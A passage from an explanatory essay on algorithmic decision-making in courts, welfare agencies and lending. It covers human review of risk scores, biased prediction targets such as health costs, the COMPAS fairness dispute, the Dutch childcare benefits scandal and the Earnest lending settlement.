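where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The model that gets Nadia's income right seven times in ten scores 0.16. A model that always gets it right scores 1, but so does a model that always gets it wrong. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that a model can be consistently wrong.

In the sentencing experiment, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. A court could make such a model give the same sentence every time for the same case without bringing it closer to what a judge would decide.

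Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers can make it more consistent. Hägele and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions. Averaging more answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged.

Taking a majority vote can make a mistake more likely. Suppose Nadia's lender runs its model nine times and follows the majority. If each run has an independent 70 per cent chance of getting her income right, the vote cuts the chance of wrongly refusing her from 30 to about 10 per cent. But if her bank statements have an unusual layout and each run has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, the vote raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 70 to about 90 per cent. The lender would see more consistent answers in both cases, and could tell which case it was in only by checking what Nadia earned.

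## How judges and caseworkers use the output

Courts, benefit agencies and banks often rely on a person to catch errors in a system's output. For example, a loan officer can check an applicant's earnings before the lender refuses a loan, so that the software's mistake does no harm. How well this works depends on what the person does with the output, so a decision can be more or less accurate than the score it was based on.

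In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they see its advice. A tool could predict better than judges and still change nothing if they ignore it. The tool uses only recorded facts, such as age and past offences. A judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness or the defendant's manner may sway the decision too. Whether overriding the tool helps depends largely on which of these prompted the judge to do it.

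### When overriding the software helps

Suppose a benefit agency's software recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, and 800 of its recommendations are right. Ruth, an official, makes the final decisions. She sees only the facts the software used, but she distrusts it and overrides 200 recommendations on instinct. If she is no better than chance at spotting the wrong ones, about 160 of the 200 were right. She corrects about 40 mistakes and makes about 160 new ones, so the number of right decisions falls from 800 to about 680.

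Her colleague Daniel can phone claimants and read their documents. Given the same 1,000 claims, he overrides 100 recommendations, correcting 70 mistakes and making 30 new ones. This raises the number of right decisions to 840.

If *o* is the share of recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and *q* is the share of those that were right, then

change in accuracy = *o*(1 − *q*) − *oq* = *o*(1 − 2*q*).

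Overriding the software improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. This is hard when the software is right 80 per cent of the time, because the judge or caseworker has to find the cases where it is wrong more often than right.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. A reviewer who turns 100 refusals into payments, 80 of them wrongly, makes the agency's decisions less accurate. But she prevents 20 wrongful refusals, which together would have done more harm than the 80 wrongful payments.

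### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can develop because checking takes effort, and a reviewer who has checked 50 correct recommendations has some reason to expect the next one to be correct.

Officials can agree with the software without showing automation bias. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court official called the case close and followed the risk score. Using a score to settle a close case may be sensible. To tell whether this was automation bias, we would need to know how carefully the official considered the case and what they would have decided without the score.

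Some reviewers don't have time to check the recommendations they approve. Suppose an official has seven hours to approve 140 recommendations, or three minutes each, but checking a file properly takes 15 minutes. She can check only 28 files, though the agency could still truthfully say that a person had approved all 140 decisions. If seven of the recommendations are wrong and she picks files at random, she will find one or two of the mistakes on average.

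People may also lose skills they no longer practise. After five years of approving the software's figures, an official who used to calculate benefits by hand might fail to notice one that is obviously too low. The court studies below compare decisions with and without a score, so they would probably miss this gradual change. An agency can have a similar problem if its skilled staff are unavailable, as happened in HMRC's child benefit exercise.

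Finally, reviewers may follow the software's advice for some people and override it for others. They can do this out of prejudice, or to serve a legitimate aim that the software doesn't account for. The best evidence comes from sentencing in Virginia.

### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and increased sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission developed a points-based risk score to select them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened after courts adopted the score statewide in July 2002.

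The commission designed the score to predict a new felony conviction within three years of a person's return to the community. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

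Defendants whose risk scores fell below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, since the two groups were otherwise similar in most respects. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score influenced judges, but they followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations.

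The researchers then estimated the overall effect by comparing how outcomes changed for defendants the score covered and for those it did not. They found no net change in incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders. The policy called only for leniency, but judges seem to have become more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, perhaps because they treated an unticked box as a warning.

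If this had put the riskiest people in prison, reoffending should have fallen. The main estimate in the 2019 paper shows a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and most other versions of the analysis show no clear change. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

One likely reason is that the score did not predict very well. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. A more complex model they built with additional facts reached only 0.591. Even judges who always followed the score would have jailed many people who would not have reoffended.

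### Why judges spared young defendants

Another likely reason is how judges treated young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. But courts have long been lenient towards young people, partly because many judges consider them less to blame for what they do. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison.

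The score still made things worse for young defendants. Relative to older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points after its adoption, and their sentences grew by about 12 per cent. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, the relative increases were 15 percentage points and about 45 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 53 per cent).

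Whether the judges were wrong to override the score depends on the aim of sentencing. If the only aim is to prevent crime, being lenient with a high-risk 20-year-old looks like a mistake. If the court must also consider how much the defendant is to blame, a judge could fully accept the forecast and still choose a shorter sentence. A perfect forecast would not settle this disagreement, so under the working test it concerns values. Stevenson and Doleac point out that studies that treat such decisions as failures of prediction may therefore exaggerate the benefit of better software.

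Judges used their discretion partly to help vulnerable people, but among high scorers they were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps across the state, but in the courts where the score seemed most influential, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants' sentences.

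Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied widely in how much they used the score and disagreed about its value. In a survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, half of judges always or almost always considered the score, while 38 per cent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." The score's influence seemed to decline over time.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

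Bail hearings can show how judges respond to advice, but they are weaker evidence about sentencing because a bail judge doesn't decide how much punishment someone deserves. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change to bail in Kentucky that made it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation.

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk by a risk tool. Judges could already see whether the tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk, and it calculated risk in the same way before and after the law. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that 90 per cent of cases in the months before the law were low or moderate risk, but judges set no money bail in only 32 per cent of these cases.

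Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, where the law recommended against money bail, with high-risk cases, where it made no recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by 50 per cent in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases. If McKay's 32 per cent rose by the same proportion, it would reach about 48 per cent, so judges would still have set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

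Part of the increase may have come from judges paying more attention to the risk ratings, which the law required them to consider. Albright estimates that judges had used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases beforehand. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 per cent increase to the recommendation itself in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

The likely explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a release that went wrong. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but when a judge keeps a harmless defendant in jail, nobody can prove that the defendant would have behaved well. Albright found support for this explanation in misdemeanour cases where the defendant had no risk factors. The rating gave judges almost no new information about these defendants, but lenient decisions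 still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001. The policy allowed judges to impose longer sentences on high scorers but didn't recommend shorter ones for anybody. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, and several judges suggested this explanation to them.

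A judge may follow a recommendation out of fear of blame, without any particular faith in the software. Training judges to be more sceptical of it would not remove that fear. Who benefits from judges' discretion also matters. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

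### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial, also at the bail stage. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners saw the assessment and a recommendation based on it in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

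The assessment modestly changed the commissioners' decisions. Among defendants who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 58 per cent got a signature bond, which requires no payment, when the commissioner did not see the score, compared with 45 per cent when the commissioner did. But new criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of all cases with the assessment and 27 per cent of those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also showed no detectable change.

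Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The assessment may have distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect on people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would behave well under one bail decision but not under another. If so, at most about 50 of every 1,000 bail decisions could have made a difference, even with a perfect tool and a perfect commissioner. The people a score identifies as likely to miss court are not necessarily those whom bail would persuade to attend.

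*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the trial to examine how accurate the decisions were. Commissioners who had not seen the recommendation disagreed with it in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for those who had. Seeing it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The researchers could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. But they had assigned cases at random, so both halves of the trial should have contained about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If commissioners in one half gave signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more of them. The researchers could therefore compare the two halves' error rates without knowing either rate.

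If the county had followed every recommendation automatically, its estimated error rate would have been higher than the commissioners' for both missed court dates and violent crime. The county would also have tended to require cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions less accurate, although models have improved since that test.

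The commissioners may have done better because they knew more. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that they had a police officer's sworn account of the events leading to the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. But when they disagreed with the recommendations, they were more lenient about two-thirds of the time. Since most defendants behaved well, leniency alone could have made the commissioners more accurate.

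The trial's results fit the wider evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and note that there is little evidence about when judges' overrides help.

### Caseworkers and loan officers

Employment caseworkers have shown even less interest in software's advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot, published by Behncke and co-authors in 2009, in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool for helping people find work. The tool suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

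Caseworkers who didn't use the software's output may have had good reasons, such as knowing that a jobseeker couldn't travel to a course. They may also have disliked being told how to do their job. Osoba and colleagues suggest that distrust, workplace culture and a lack of explanation can all stop staff from using software's output. Whatever the reason, more accurate estimates would not have fixed the problem.

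With fraud checks, the greater danger may be that staff accept the software's output too readily. Michigan's investigators, for example, seem to have missed a great many of the software's mistakes. DWP guards against this by hiding its model's flags from staff. But staff then don't know what made a claim look suspicious, so they may look in the wrong place.

These findings don't transfer easily to loan officers, who work for a business that wants to make profitable loans. But like judges, they face an uneven risk of blame. As McKay points out, a lender can see when a borrower defaults, but it doesn't learn whether someone it refused would have repaid. A loan officer who overrides Nadia's refusal would have to explain any missed payments, while one who confirms it will probably never hear of her again. Officers might therefore catch risky approvals but let wrongful refusals through.

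### Whether human review is a real safeguard

Some laws give people the right to human review of an automated decision. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. An agency might hesitate to let unreliable software decide cases alone but feel comfortable using it if an official approves each decision. If the official can't catch the mistakes, the software's output effectively determines the outcome, and the official may get the blame.

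In HMRC's child benefit exercise, staff carried out each suspension, so HMRC could say that it did not use automated decision-making. But their involvement gave little protection to the thousands of parents who were entitled to the money.

The same case shows that reviewers need information that can contradict the software, such as HMRC's payroll records, and the time and skill to use that information. Lin and colleagues' experiments with untrained people showed that more facts are not always enough.

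Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the system, which the staff who reviewed Idaho's disability appeals felt they lacked. Virginia's judges had that authority and used it often, but they may not be independent in practice. The state's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and a lenient sentence could count against a judge if the defendant reoffends.

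Green's argument is a good reason not to accept human review as a substitute for sound software, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewers. Following every recommendation in Dane County would probably have made bail decisions worse, and Michigan's investigators seem to have prevented some false accusations.

An agency that relies on reviewers should find out how many of the software's mistakes they catch. It could add 100 cases with known errors to their normal work and count how many they correct. Suppose they correct 20, and the software gets 5 per cent of real cases wrong. If the reviewers correct the same share of those errors and add none of their own, 4 per cent of the final decisions will still be wrong.

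## Systems that pursue the wrong aim or share errors unfairly

Even if reviewers caught all of the software's mistakes, they would only ensure that it did its assigned job, and that job can reflect bad choices about values. Someone has already chosen what the model predicts, how high a score must be before anyone acts on it and, perhaps without noticing, whether it matters that wrong decisions affect one group more often than another.

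### Arrests and repayments as targets

Developers can train a model only on an outcome that somebody has recorded. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tool that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment. It predicts whether a child will go into foster care or the family will receive several referrals within two years. Both depend on what neighbours, teachers and officials do, as well as on how the parents behave.

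Courts have the same problem when they use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, which means many offenders never enter the records.

This would matter less if police caught the same share of offenders everywhere. Suppose that in two imaginary neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, 300 of every 1,000 people commit a burglary. Police arrest 60 per cent of the burglars in Northside and 30 per cent in Southside, so the records show 180 offenders per 1,000 people in Northside and 90 in Southside. A model that predicted arrest perfectly would flag twice as many people in Northside as in Southside, even though burglary is equally common in both. Checking its predictions against later arrests would not reveal the problem,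 because the same policing produces those arrests.

Lenders usually predict repayment, which measures their own interest well but not the borrower's. If Nadia gets her van loan at 30 per cent interest and makes every payment by leaving her heating off all winter, the model counts the loan as a success. It may count the loan as a failure if she misses the last two payments, even if the loan saves her business. Predicting repayment protects some people from loans they cannot afford, but it gives the lender no reason to distinguish a borrower who repays comfortably from one who repays by going without.

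### Measuring illness by its cost

The clearest measurement of a bad proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and target, along with records of what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

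The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did this well and did not use race. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found little sign of bias.

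The researchers found the bias by counting illnesses. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Ranking patients by an accurate forecast of spending therefore placed Black patients below white patients who were less ill.

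The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent. "Avoidable costs" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
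| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new group also accounted for more of the chronic illness but less of the spending.

The paper's summary reports a much larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but this comes from a simulation, not from a new target. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This shows how large the gap was, and none of the new models closed it.

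Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised their share to 29.2 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

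Predicting cost made some sense because one purpose of the programme was to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and much of the industry did the same. Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But better forecasts of spending could not have removed the harm, so this was a value failure, even though nobody seems to have intended it.

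The choice of inputs can also matter, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this using the same health-care example. When a model predicts a bad target, extra information can do harm by making the predictions more accurate. For instance, people who live far from the hospital may use less care, so adding each patient's distance would improve a forecast of spending but push sick people in remote areas further down the list.

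*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three health targets from a sample of 1,024 patients. A hospital could use the method to spot a biased target before building a full model. It would help a court less, because it can compare only recorded outcomes.

### How certain to be before acting

Even with the right target, someone has to decide how high a risk justifies action, such as stopping a benefit.

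Let *r* be the probability that a claimant is being overpaid. Let C_FP be the harm of a false positive, here a wrongly stopped benefit, and C_FN the harm of a false negative, a missed overpayment. Stopping the benefit does harm only if the claimant is entitled to it, so the expected harm is (1 − *r*) × C_FP. The expected harm of leaving it alone is *r* × C_FN. The agency should therefore stop the payment when

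(1 − *r*) × C_FP ≤ *r* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*r* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wrongly stopping a benefit is as bad as missing an overpayment, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the agency should not stop the benefit of a claimant whose risk of overpayment is 70 per cent.

Views about these harms differ widely in criminal justice. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For risk tools, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Those ratios give thresholds of about 28 and 6 per cent for classifying someone as high risk. A legal system could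 therefore require 91 per cent certainty to convict people and then treat them as high risk on a 6 per cent chance of reoffending.

The formula also implies that a system with threshold *t* treats a false positive as *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative. In HMRC's child benefit exercise, about 39 per cent of the completed enquiries found an ineligible parent. If every flagged parent had a 39 per cent chance of being ineligible, stopping payments at once made sense only if a wrongful stop was less than about two-thirds as bad as a missed overpayment. HMRC could not have known the exact percentage beforehand, but it could have asked what ratio it was willing to accept.

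The harm of a false positive depends on what the agency does with the flag. A letter asking for proof harms an eligible parent much less than a missing payment, so a 39 per cent risk could easily justify sending the letter but not stopping payment. An agency that uses one threshold for both ignores that difference.

The calculation needs calibrated scores and assumes that correct decisions do no harm. A more basic objection is that nobody can measure a week in jail and a burglary on the same scale. Even if that is true, a court that acts on a risk score has to choose a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. Stating the ratio at least lets other people challenge it.

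### The dispute over COMPAS

A threshold can be reasonable overall and still produce very different errors for different groups. ProPublica made this complaint about COMPAS, the risk tool that predicted correctly for about 65 per cent of defendants in the experiments described earlier.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed by officials in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then looked for new arrests within two years, and counted any score above four out of ten, a medium or high rating, as a flag. The table gives their results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, with base rates calculated from their counts.

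| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk rating. Among those whom police did arrest again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low rating.

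Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with the kind of figure in the last row. Among flagged defendants, about the same share of Black and white people were later rearrested, a property Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis showed that COMPAS was well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested.

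Some critics also said that the journalists had set the cut-off for a flag too low. Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained with a cut-off of seven. The gap shrank but did not disappear when she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before this adjustment and 1.72 times as high after it.

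*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the share of flags that were right but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, although the base rates in the table are probably too high.

### Why both sides could be right

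ProPublica began with people who were not rearrested and asked how many of them COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe began with people whom COMPAS had flagged and asked how many were rearrested. Chouldechova showed how the two answers depend on each other:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and *p* is the group's base rate. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

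Counting people in two hypothetical groups of 1,000 defendants shows why the equation holds. The groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
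| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who reoffend. But someone who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher reoffending rate. More of that group reoffends, so the tool flags more of its members, both correctly and wrongly, and the wrongly flagged come from a smaller pool of people who would not have reoffended.

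The designer can choose which figure to make unequal. According to Chouldechova, if a court kept flags equally reliable for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, the tool would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of a flag differ between groups, for example by using different cut-offs. But a court that did this would openly hold defendants to different standards by race.

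### What the impossibility result proves

The equation underlies what researchers call an impossibility result. If two groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated, their averages cannot in general match across the two groups both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

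The result shows that Northpointe could not have satisfied both standards, but it gives no reason to prefer the one Northpointe met, so it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. It also doesn't show that the measured base rates are correct. In the Northside example, the gap in arrests came entirely from policing, and a tool that accurately reproduced that gap would have looked equally reliable in both places.

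It also doesn't determine the size of the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the two groups of 1,000 would be 10 and about 4 per cent, instead of 40 and 17 per cent. Better prediction would therefore greatly reduce the unfairness, but the evidence on reoffending suggests that a court may not be able to get a tool that good.

How much the gap matters depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives everyone with a low score the minimum sentence and everyone with a high score the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra sentence for the group with more false positives is then

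(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If flagged defendants received sentences 12 months longer than unflagged ones, and the error rates matched those in Broward County, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a flag led to voluntary job training instead, the same gap in error rates would give Black defendants more help.

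### When people respond to the system

The impossibility result takes base rates as given. Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) examines what happens if people change their behaviour because of how the system will treat them.

In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income truthfully. Compliance has a personal cost, *c*, and a favourable decision is worth *v*. If people who comply have a chance *T* of a favourable decision and people who don't have a chance *F*, a person complies when

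*c* ≤ *v*(*T* − *F*).

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, half of one group would comply without any incentive, but only 16 per cent of the other would, because compliance costs its members more. Penn and Patty add some randomness to the decisions so that *T* and *F* are the same for both groups. They then increase the value of a favourable decision for the group with higher costs until half of its members comply too. Because the base rates are now equal, the decisions can have equal error rates and be equally reliable for both groups.

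The drawback of this solution is that the same decision is worth more to members of one group than to members of the other. Penn and Patty prove that this inequality is unavoidable when compliance is consistently more burdensome for one group. In other cases, identical stakes can work. In one example, the same reward leads 84 per cent of each group to comply. But in another, identical stakes can make the groups equal only by penalising compliance, which reduces it to 16 per cent in both.

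This is a mathematical argument, with no data on real claimants or defendants. It applies best where people know how the system will judge them and can still act differently, as when they report income to a benefit agency. It doesn't fit judgements about a criminal record, which a defendant can't change. An agency might prefer to make compliance easier, perhaps with a shorter form, instead of giving one group a larger reward. Penn and Patty leave this option aside because an agency may be unable to observe or reduce how hard it is for people to comply.

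### The case for each kind of fairness

Supporters of calibration can argue that it lets a court treat people with the same risk alike. Suppose a court flags anyone with a risk of at least 40 per cent. In one group, 500 people have a 50 per cent risk and 500 have a 10 per cent risk. In another, 200 have a 50 per cent risk and 800 have a 10 per cent risk. The false positive rate is about 36 per cent in the first group and 12 per cent in the second, yet the court has treated everyone with the same risk identically. To make the rates equal, it would have to flag some people and release others with the same risk because they belonged to different groups.

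The case for equal error rates starts with a man who is flagged as likely to reoffend but never would have. The court could not tell him apart from people who would reoffend, and he suffers for its mistake. It doesn't help him that flags are equally reliable across groups. If harmless people in one group are wrongly flagged three times as often as those in another, the first group bears much more of the burden of a policy meant to protect everybody. Penn and Patty add that equal error rates give people in each group the same chance of being rewarded for good behaviour.

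Another standard, statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though she thinks it may suit hiring or university admissions. It makes most sense when the recorded differences between groups can't be trusted. If a benefit agency has mostly investigated immigrants in the past, its records will show more fraud among immigrants whether or not they commit more. Checking the same share of each group would at least stop the agency from using those records to justify investigating immigrants more often.

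None of these standards covers a system that treats every group equally badly. O'Sullivan argues that an algorithm that flags poor families for fraud investigations at the same rate in every racial group would solve nothing if mass surveillance of the poor is itself wrong. His objection would apply even if Amsterdam had succeeded in building its fair fraud model.

Narayanan thinks that statistical measures in general can help people notice discrimination in the wider process, but that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He considers how strongly to correct a disparity a political question, and thinks that presenting it as a technical one hides the disagreement. That seems right, although the measures are still useful, as he acknowledges. ProPublica's false positive rates drew public attention to risk scores in a way that complaints about procedure rarely do.

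In the courts, the choice between equal error rates and calibration should probably depend on what a flag leads to. If it can lead to jail, the burden on people who would have done no harm deserves great weight, and equal error rates measure more directly how groups share that burden. If it leads only to an offer of help, reaching the people with the greatest need matters more, and calibration comes closer to measuring that.

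### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The choice of fairness measure would have made little difference to many of the people harmed in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit and from 2013 used a risk model to select applications for checking. Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at 30,000. Some of those accusations came from investigators pursuing whole groups of families who had used the same childminding agency, rather than from the model.

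One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents of other nationalities could be entitled to the benefit if they lived in the Netherlands lawfully, so nationality alone was no evidence of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. O'Sullivan mistakenly suggests that the input was dual nationality, though the tax authority did keep records of second nationalities for years after it should have deleted them.

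Improved predictions would not settle whether the model should have used nationality. Suppose that foreign parents did make more mistakes on their applications because the forms were complicated and in Dutch. Nationality would then help a model find incorrect forms, and the model might even be well calibrated. But it would also direct fraud investigators to people who had misunderstood a question. Whether to treat a group's difficulty with a form as a reason to suspect its members is a question about values.

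The recovery rules did at least as much damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €8,000. If she could prove that she had paid €1,900 of her €2,000 share, but not the last €100, she could owe the full €8,000. Officials also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

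Even perfect software would have found the missing €100, applied the rule correctly and sent this mother the same demand. The recovery rule was therefore a value failure, although the false accusations of fraud were mostly capability failures.

The rule also changed how certain the tax authority needed to be. If a wrongful demand harms a family by only its face value of €8,000, and missing the shortfall costs the state €100, the authority needs to be almost 99 per cent sure (8,000 / 8,100) before demanding repayment. Counting the effects of debt on the family would raise that threshold. The authority was making demands on much weaker evidence.

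Narayanan presents the scandal as a failure of procedural protection, because the parents had no proper way to explain themselves or appeal. That is true of many of the accusations, but appealing against the recovery rule was of little use while the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of it, which it did until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

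### Earnest and the borrower's college

Nationality was an explicit input in the Dutch model. In lending, a more common worry is that a model disadvantages a racial group without using race as an input. Massachusetts raised this concern about Earnest, an American student loan company, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's claims.

The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. Suppose two nurses have the same salary, savings and payment history, but 3 per cent of borrowers from the first nurse's college default, compared with 12 per cent from the second's. A model with this input may charge the second nurse more, or refuse her, because of other borrowers' defaults. According to the state, the practice made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to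 be refused or offered worse terms.

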